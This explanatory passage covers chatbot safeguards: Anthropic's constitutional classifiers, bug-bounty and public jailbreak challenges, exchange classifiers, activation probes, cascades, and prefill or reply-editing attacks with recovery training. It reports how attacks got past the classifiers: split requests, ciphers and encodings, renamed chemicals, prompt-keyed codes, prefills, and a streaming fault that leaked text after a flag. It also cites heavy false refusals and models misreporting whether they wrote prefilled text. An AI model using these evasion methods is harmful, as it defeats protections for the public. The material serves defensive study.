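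Sharma and colleagues gave up some accuracy in the output classifier to make streaming simple. In their tests, both classifiers performed better when they generated the classification as a word, as a language model normally does, than when they used a value head. The team used the more accurate design for the input classifier but kept the value head for the output classifier because it was easier to run on every token.

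### Two months of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part over two months. They were offered up to $15,000 to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

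A grading model compared each answer with those of a version of Claude without safety training. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unrestricted model. When the researchers required about the same detail, no participant answered more than six questions across all their reports.

The grading probably made some attacks look more successful than they were. In many of the best-scoring reports, the attacker had rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, or had drawn out a very long answer that happened to include the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than the unrestricted model's.

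The prototype also made many false refusals. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Although the attackers failed, no company could offer a system this strict to the public.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple calculation to show why partial answers might not be enough for a weapon. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and a person completes each step with probability 0.95 when the chatbot gives full detail and 0.5 when it gives half. An unrestricted model gives full detail every time, so the person finishes with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Based on the best participant's results, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The probability of completing one step is then

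0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the probability of completing all 50 is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. The calculation treats the steps as independent and gives the person one attempt at each. Somebody who could repeat a failed step or ask a follow-up question would do much better, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, so the exact reduction means little. The calculation does explain why they cared more about attacks that work on nearly every question than about single harmful answers.

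### A fault in the delivery code

One report in the HackerOne programme at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful responses, but an error in the surrounding software allowed participants to receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

That is roughly 100 words of English, enough for a short set of instructions. It is also many times longer than the median delays of 5 to 17 tokens in *Run One, Get Two*, so a fault of this kind can expose more text than the classifier's delay in flagging a response. In a streaming defence, the model writes tokens, the classifier scores them, and other software sends them to the user. If that software keeps sending text after a flag, a better classifier won't help. Tests that only score a classifier on stored responses can't reveal such a fault, so a developer also has to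 test the complete service, as Sharma and colleagues recommend.

### Tests with one classifier and with both

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prototype contributed. They took a random 10% of the prompts from the HackerOne programme and sent them to Claude with different defences active.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training only | 14% |
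| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rates are low even without a defence, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers. The input classifier stopped most of the attacks that still worked, and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remainder. These figures don't show which classifier is stronger, because there is no rate for the output classifier alone, and it might have caught many of the attacks that the input classifier blocked first.

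In another test, the researchers tested each classifier separately on types of jailbreak that they had left out of the training data. The output classifier did better on these attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a prompt unfamiliar to the input classifier may still lead to a familiar kind of answer. Some of these jailbreaks also made Claude's answers worse, and the output classifier may have been more likely to flag the poor answers.

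### The revised system and its costs

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that refused fewer harmless requests. They trained smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. They expanded the harmless categories and chose thresholds that kept false refusals below set limits.

Anthropic's blog post about the study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. With safety training alone, 86% of the attacks succeeded, and the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table above because the prompts were different. The researchers had removed prompts that didn't work even on a model without safety training, so a high success rate against the model without classifiers was to be expected.

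This test judged complete outputs, so the researchers also checked whether the classifier would stop a live response in time. They cut each response off at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks, but in 117 of the blocked attacks (1.17% of the total), the text before the cut already contained harmful information.

The classifiers increased the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for chemistry. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. Larger classifiers made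 fewer of these errors, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to recognise harmless technical questions.

The revised system needed 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from the models' prices and the average length of real conversations, assuming for simplicity that the output classifier ran once on each complete response. The average input was about 19,300 tokens, because it included the earlier conversation and any documents, while the average response was 607 tokens. Both classifiers were based on the same model, and the input classifier read about 97% of the tokens they processed, so nearly all the extra computing power went to checking inputs.

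### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the system, spending about 3,700 hours in total.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, found a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's method was close to universal, but it needed changes for some questions and had to include parts of one answer in the prompt. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

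The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although on a live service it could have updated them or investigated users who repeatedly set them off. But a real attacker may have more than a week and doesn't have to report a successful method. Anthropic says the most successful strategies included using ciphers and other encodings to get answers past the output classifier, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words.

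## What gets past output moderation, and does reading the prompt with the response help?

The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system reads the response without the prompt, so an attacker can try to make a forbidden answer look harmless on its own. Anthropic kept testing the system after the public challenge, and in January 2026 Sharma and colleagues described two types of attack that got past it. Their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also presents a replacement that checks the prompt and response together and costs much less to run.

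### Split requests and disguised responses

One type of attack breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text, and has the chatbot put them back together. The input classifier receives every piece, but the whole request doesn't appear until the chatbot starts to respond. The output classifier could still catch the answer, so the attacker may have to disguise it too.

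The other type gets past moderation mainly because it is disguised. A better output classifier could learn to decode Base64, but not a private code like the school tutor's "green, blue, green", because the key is in the prompt, which the classifier doesn't read.

The formulas in earlier sections used h(y), as if the response alone determined whether it breaks the rules. With a private code the prompt matters too, so the function becomes h(x, y). A classifier that reads only the response can at best estimate

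r(y) = Σ P(x | y) h(x, y)

where the sum runs over all the prompts x that could have led to the response y. Suppose the tutor writes "green, blue, green" 1,000 times a month, and one of those replies is a coded solution. Then r is 0.001, and the classifier has to either block 999 harmless lists of colours or let the solution through. A classifier that also reads the prompt can tell these cases apart, provided it can interpret the code.

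### The cost to the attacker

These attacks also make the chatbot's answers worse. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split the request and disguised the response.

GPQA questions have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. Under one attack, the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and under the other it kept about 49%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive faulty instructions without knowing it.

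The difference between the two results is less reassuring, because Sharma and colleagues take it as a sign that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. The test also left out disguises that depend on the prompt, which are the hardest for an output classifier to detect, so it doesn't show how much those disguises reduce the model's ability. Choosing among four answers is also a different task from writing a long set of instructions, where one error may spoil the result.

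### Reading the prompt with the response

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt, as an input classifier does. It then scores each new batch of tokens as the chatbot writes its response, with the conversation as context. Like the Streaming Content Monitor, it reuses stored computations instead of reprocessing the earlier text for every batch.

Sharma and colleagues' ordinary input classifier also worked as an exchange classifier, so they didn't need a special training method. They expected it to help against split requests because the chatbot often reassembles the pieces in a way that resembles a cipher, and the input classifier had already learned to block ciphers.

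The researchers compared the exchange classifier with their own implementation of the 2025 design, which they call the "last generation". In both systems, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 checked the prompts. A smaller model checked the responses in the older design, but the Haiku classifier also checked them in the newer one, which therefore used about 50% more compute. The researchers set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

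Anthropic then paid people to attack the systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants had to find one strategy that got answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

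Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, so the rate per attempt fell by about half. But the exchange classifier both used a larger model to read the responses and gave that model the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a large classifier on every response takes a lot of computing power, and most responses are harmless. In a cascade, a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can set the first threshold low.

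The cascade blocks an attack only if both stages flag it:

P(blocked) = P(first stage flags) × P(second stage flags, given that the first did)

If each of these probabilities is 95%, for example, the cascade blocks about 90% of attacks. Sharma and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test data.

Their second stage was a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and their first stage was a model that cost about a third as much. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs roughly

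1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. The complete system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The new second-stage classifier would have been three times cheaper even without a first stage.

Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the researchers looked for a replacement that needed less.

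### Activation probes

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. An activation probe uses the same numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful, without running a second model on the conversation.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this idea on prompts about biological weapons. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and compared the probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. A probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, while adding almost no computation. They also retrained only the last layer of the guarded model to work as a classifier, and it did about as well as a separate classifier that added 25%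 to the computation.

Both methods also worked as the first stage of a cascade, where they cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than its compute-heavy second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more false alarms than real attacks.

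They warned that they hadn't tested the probes against attacks designed to fool probes. Their test set included attacks from the 2025 programme, but those had been aimed at other classifiers. Probes might be easier to fool, in part because they belong to the model under attack. A cascade may also create a new weakness, since an attacker who can get the lightweight first stage to score a prompt as clearly harmless avoids the second stage.

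Sharma and colleagues built a probe that also covers the response. After token t, it computes

zₜ = v · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token. Training sets the weights v and the constant b. The sum zₜ, called a logit, can be any number, and σ turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 4 means about 98%, 0 means 50%, and −4 means about 2%.

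A probe needs much less computation than running another language model. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Smoothing the scores

To keep one accidental high score from stopping a harmless response, the researchers average the logits of the last M tokens during training:

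z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

They use M = 16. If 15 of the logits are −4 and one is 8, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. The unusual token alone would have a probability above 99.9%.

Smoothing also delays detection. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 when the harmful text begins, a 16-token average doesn't become positive until the ninth harmful token. A longer window would reduce accidental flags but let more text through. In the researchers' tests, windows much longer or shorter than 16 tokens worked less well. On the live service, they use an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number between tokens.

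### Harmless openings

As in the 2025 system, each training exchange has a single label for the whole text. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score an innocent opening by how often training exchanges with that opening were harmful, for example 0.5 if half of them were.

On a real service, however, nearly all the exchanges that open this way may be harmless. If the probe gave each of these openings a probability of 0.5, it would block many harmless exchanges unless the developer raised the threshold, which would let more attacks through. The probe works better if it can treat the opening as harmless and raise its score when the harmful text appears.

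Sharma and colleagues achieve this by giving different tokens different weights in the loss:

L = Σ wₜ · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy from the previous section, and y is the label. Both sums run over the tokens from M to the end of the exchange. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with high logits get most of the weight. τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those tokens, and with a very large τ all tokens count equally. The researchers use τ = 1.

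For a simple example, take an exchange with only three scored tokens, whose averaged logits are −4, −4 and 4.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.4 | 4.0 |

If the exchange is harmful, the new weights barely penalize the probe for the two low scores at the beginning. If it is harmless, the penalty for the high score at the end is about three times as large as before. This suits a streaming system, in which one flag is enough to stop a response.

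The 2025 output classifier handled the same problem by training on its highest score so far. Probes trained that way did worse than probes trained with the new loss. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

Sharma and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. They set all the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier and beat the smaller classifier from the first cascade, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The 1.4% figure may also be an underestimate, because the test counted an attack as blocked even if the flag came after some harmful text.

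Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or averaging two separate classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, so each could correct more of the other's mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the test, which slightly favours the combinations. This probably matters little, because equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

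Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier worried about the opposite, that probes might be easier to fool. Testing probes on stored attacks can't settle the question, because the attacks' writers couldn't adjust them in response to the probe.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system uses both logits:

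z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, if the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the final logit is −0.7, so the classifier can outweigh the probe's false alarm. But the classifier never runs if the probe's score doesn't pass the threshold.

The researchers ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so five in every 10,000 exchanges would end in a refusal.

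### Four systems compared

The table shows all four systems. The intervals are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| System | Guarded model | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
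| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The reduction in computing power is large and doesn't depend on rare events. The figures compare the classifiers with each other, not with the chatbot they guard. Anthropic says the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

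The size of the drop in refusals depends on which older system is the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured from the increase of 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about 32% from the "last generation" in the table, a later implementation that refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final system also refused more traffic than the exchange classifier or the first cascade. These differences are hard to interpret because the systems handled different traffic at different times.

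### Is the newest system harder to break?

The vulnerability rate in the table falls by almost three-quarters from the oldest system to the newest. But the newest system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, and all four intervals overlap. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, chance would still split the 14 vulnerabilities this strongly in the newest one's favour about 15% of the time.

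There is better evidence that the three newer systems as a group are harder to break. All three read the prompt with the response, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favour a little under 5% of the time.

Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because the attempts weren't independent. One person might submit thousands of variations on the same idea. On the final system, participants made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or more than 100 an hour, so many were probably automated or nearly identical.

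The tests also used different guarded models, although Sharma and colleagues argue that this mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the two cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop. They also raised the top reward and cut payments for attacks that answered fewer questions. A participant whose attack worked on six questions therefore had less reason to submit it, and unreported attacks don't raise the vulnerability rate. It isn't clear whether these changes made the newer systems look better or worse overall.

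Discovery times also give mixed evidence on whether reading the prompt with the response helps. Against the older system, four attacks drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and participants said these attacks took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find in the first cascade, and the only one in the final system took 30.

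Sharma and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, but participants found only one vulnerability in that system, so its discovery time is also the minimum. When participants find 13, the fastest discovery will usually take much less time than the average, even if the system is no easier to break. The times are also self-reported, and the 27-hour average covers only attacks that worked on every question, so it isn't directly comparable with the 33-hour average.

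No participant found an attack on either cascade that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The table's vulnerability count excludes these because it covers only what the programme's participants found. A reward programme can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that a more skilled or better-equipped attacker would find.

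### Tests by governments and results on newer models

Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that these two government institutes, which test AI models, found a range of vulnerabilities in several versions of the classifiers, before and after deployment. According to Computer Weekly, UK AISI found a way past every system it tested, regardless of developer, although the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

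Results for Anthropic's later models are mixed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the newer filtering design as Anthropic's current system, in use since early 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for both cybersecurity and biology, and passes flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, its official safety report, that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers detected the tasks so reliably. These tests measured ability, so they don't show how the classifiers would handle a task that someone tried to disguise.

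Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, governments and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, however, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that this was a minor jailbreak because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

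The low refusal rate in the January paper also doesn't apply to Fable 5. In the Understanding AI article's test, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

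Anthropic says that the safeguards for Fable 5.1, released in September, block 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than before. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. A platform can reduce false refusals this way without making its classifier more accurate.

### Requests split across conversations

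An exchange classifier reads a prompt together with its response, but it can't take account of conversations it doesn't receive. A user can therefore ask for one part of a task in each of several conversations, with no need to disguise the responses, and combine the answers outside the chatbot.

Anthropic has started to monitor for this kind of misuse. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a system for business customers, opened in November 2026, that looks for patterns across many interactions and reports suspicious ones to the customer's security team. Anthropic cited an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which attackers divided the work among several AI agents.

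Another monitoring method reuses the chatbot's own computations, as the probe does. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to have it assess the safety of the conversation. The software has already stored Claude's computations for the conversation, so the assessment requires processing only a few extra tokens. With a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

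These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which can also be wrong. The attacker's text is still in the context during the assessment, so an attacker could try to influence the assessment too. Because the assessment comes after the response, it can't prevent the user from reading a harmful answer. It can still help the provider find misuse that the other checks missed, and Zhang and colleagues say it has uncovered large-scale cases of this kind since June.

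## Why does editing a chatbot's reply weaken its refusals?

A user can also attack a chatbot by changing its side of the conversation. This can work because the model continues the text it receives in the same way, no matter who wrote it.

Suppose a cinema trains its chatbot not to reveal how films end. When a customer asks about an ending, the chatbot nearly always begins with a refusal. It begins with "In the final scene" only once in 1,000 replies, but 90% of the replies that begin this way give the ending away. The probability of a spoiler by this route is

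P(opening | question) × P(spoiler | question, opening) = 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

If the customer can write the opening of the chatbot's reply, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability of a spoiler rises to 0.9. This happens without any change to the cinema's training, because that training worked almost entirely by making the opening unlikely.

### Three kinds of response editing

The customer in this example used a prefill. If the last message in a request belongs to the assistant, a model that supports prefill continues immediately from that text, according to Anthropic's API reference page *Create a Message*.

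A developer can also change earlier replies in an API request, for example by replacing the chatbot's refusal with "I'm happy to discuss spoilers" and then sending the customer's next question. The model starts a new reply, so it can refuse again, but the history now contains a false example of the chatbot ignoring its rule.

In a consumer app, a user might rewrite a reply the app has already displayed. If the app saves the new wording and sends it to the model with the next message, this has the same effect as an edit in an API request. If the user changes only the copy on their own screen, the model still receives the original, so the edit could mislead someone who sees a screenshot but doesn't affect the model.

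### Can a model tell which words are its own?

A model that reliably detected edits could learn to disregard them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for this ability in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, so that they wouldn't mistake an ordinary refusal for detection. They chose questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other answer into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier reply, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text.

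Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these edits, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an edit. When asked more explicitly, it detected 95% of the edits to its reasoning. However, models rarely mention an edit unless asked. When Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue conversations that contained replaced replies, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever commented on the replacement.

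Detecting an edit is also different from resisting it. When the researchers wrote the start of the reply, Opus 4.5 went along with the inserted preference in 28% of cases but later identified the text as foreign. In another 12%, it returned to its usual answer but didn't identify the text as foreign.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, prefilled ten open-weight models' replies to harmful requests with harmful openings, then asked each model whether it had meant to say that. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models answered that they had intended the reply 25.3% of the time on average. The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill.

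When the models denied writing a reply, they mostly gave safety as the reason. Nguyen and colleagues then altered six of the models to suppress the internal signal associated with refusal, and those models became almost as likely to claim prefilled replies as replies they had written. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise prefilled text therefore seems to be a judgement that the text is harmful, which wouldn't help them detect an edit that looks innocent.

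There is some evidence that models process their own text differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's predictions:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and H is 0 when the model is certain which token comes next. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when it read its own replies than when it read other models' replies to the same questions. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. But G. and Lindsey found that models use a different mechanism when asked to identify a prefill. A model can also continue a reply it didn't write even when it is less certain about the next word.

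### Safety training and the first few tokens

In the cinema example, training changed the opening of the reply but not what followed it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real safety training has much the same pattern. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the original models, which had no safety training. For each of 330 harmful requests they had a harmful answer h, and at each position k in that answer they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

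D(k) = Σ P_chat(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) · log [P_chat(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, h₁…hₖ₋₁)]

Here x is the request, and the sum again runs over every possible next token v. D is 0 if both models make the same prediction and grows as the predictions diverge. D was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the original model did.

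A second experiment shows why such training can look successful. Qi and colleagues took the Llama 2 model from before its safety training and started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model could already continue a refusal, so a developer only has to teach it to begin one. Ordinary training also does little to teach the model more than this. People who write example refusals rarely begin them with part of the forbidden answer. In reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

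Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute the pattern to the size of the training corrections. When a model gives the correct next token a probability p, training on that token raises its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. For example, if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02 and a later word has a probability of 0.9, their corrections are proportional to 0.98 and 0.1. Training therefore changes the opening much more than the rest of the refusal.

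The formal proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain, but in the two Llama models measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5. The argument plausibly explains why safety training tends to be shallow, but it doesn't prove that safety training has to be.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed training on "safety recovery examples", in which a harmful answer suddenly turns into a refusal. The cinema's version might be "In the final scene, the detective I'm sorry, I can't reveal the ending." For a refusal r, the training minimises

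−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)

In half of the cases k is 0, so the refusal comes at the start as usual. In the other half, the model has to recover after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The training used only 256 such examples, together with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
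|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changes to the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training reduced the model's usefulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with an older OpenAI model's, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The prompt attack in the table still worked fairly often, and further training on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety training.

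Later work found that the protection fades with longer prefills. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested prefills of up to thousands of tokens. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer in place, models trained to recover in this way refused only about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers counted refusals by searching for standard phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed refusals worded differently.

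The position of the harmful text matters too. Lyu and colleagues tested replies that start with a refusal and turn harmful later. They compared ordinary refusal training, recovery training like Qi and colleagues', and their own method. Their method samples 32 random positions in a refusal, picks the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text, and trains the model to recover from there. The ranges below cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

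| Training | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from the start of a reply | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from any position | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training at varied positions nearly solved the problem it was designed for, but gave no advantage when the harmful text came first. When the reply began with 100 tokens of harmful text, about one attack in five succeeded against either kind of recovery training. Both methods had used 50-token passages in training, so these passages were also longer than the training examples.

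Other researchers have changed the order of the training material. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text more strongly throughout a reply and made models more resistant to prefills. Its measure of suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average across three models.

Teaching a model to disown an edited reply is a less promising approach. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to answer more accurately when asked whether they had meant a reply. The training could improve those answers, but it didn't help the models answer the question about tampering, and prefill attacks became more successful against most of them.

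### Recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, so a prefill can also supply the start of that reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several open models the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The share of safe replies from one 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72% to 35%.

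They then used reinforcement learning to train two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to recover from bad reasoning. Some harmful requests came with reasoning for complying, and some harmless ones with reasoning for refusing. The reward depended on the final reply, so the model scored well only if it rejected that reasoning.

Adding the planted reasoning to reinforcement learning raised average safety scores by 12.3% on plainly harmful requests and 21% on jailbreaks. It also raised helpfulness by 7.8% on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Most safety training makes false refusals more common, and Peng and colleagues probably avoided this because their examples included both wrongly complying and wrongly refusing.

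### Going back and checking again

A model can also learn to discard what it has written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model produces a special reset token when its reply becomes unsafe, then starts again. The software removes everything before the reset from the final output. But if the platform streams the reply, the user may already have read the discarded part, as happened with DeepSeek's deleted answers.

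Starting again also discards the harmless part of a long reply. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trains the model to mark and replace only the unsafe passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model output the type of violation and how far back to go, so it doesn't have to copy out the passage first. It also warns that the training data can make a model less useful, since a model trained on data from an earlier backtracking method did significantly worse on ordinary user requests than a standard model.

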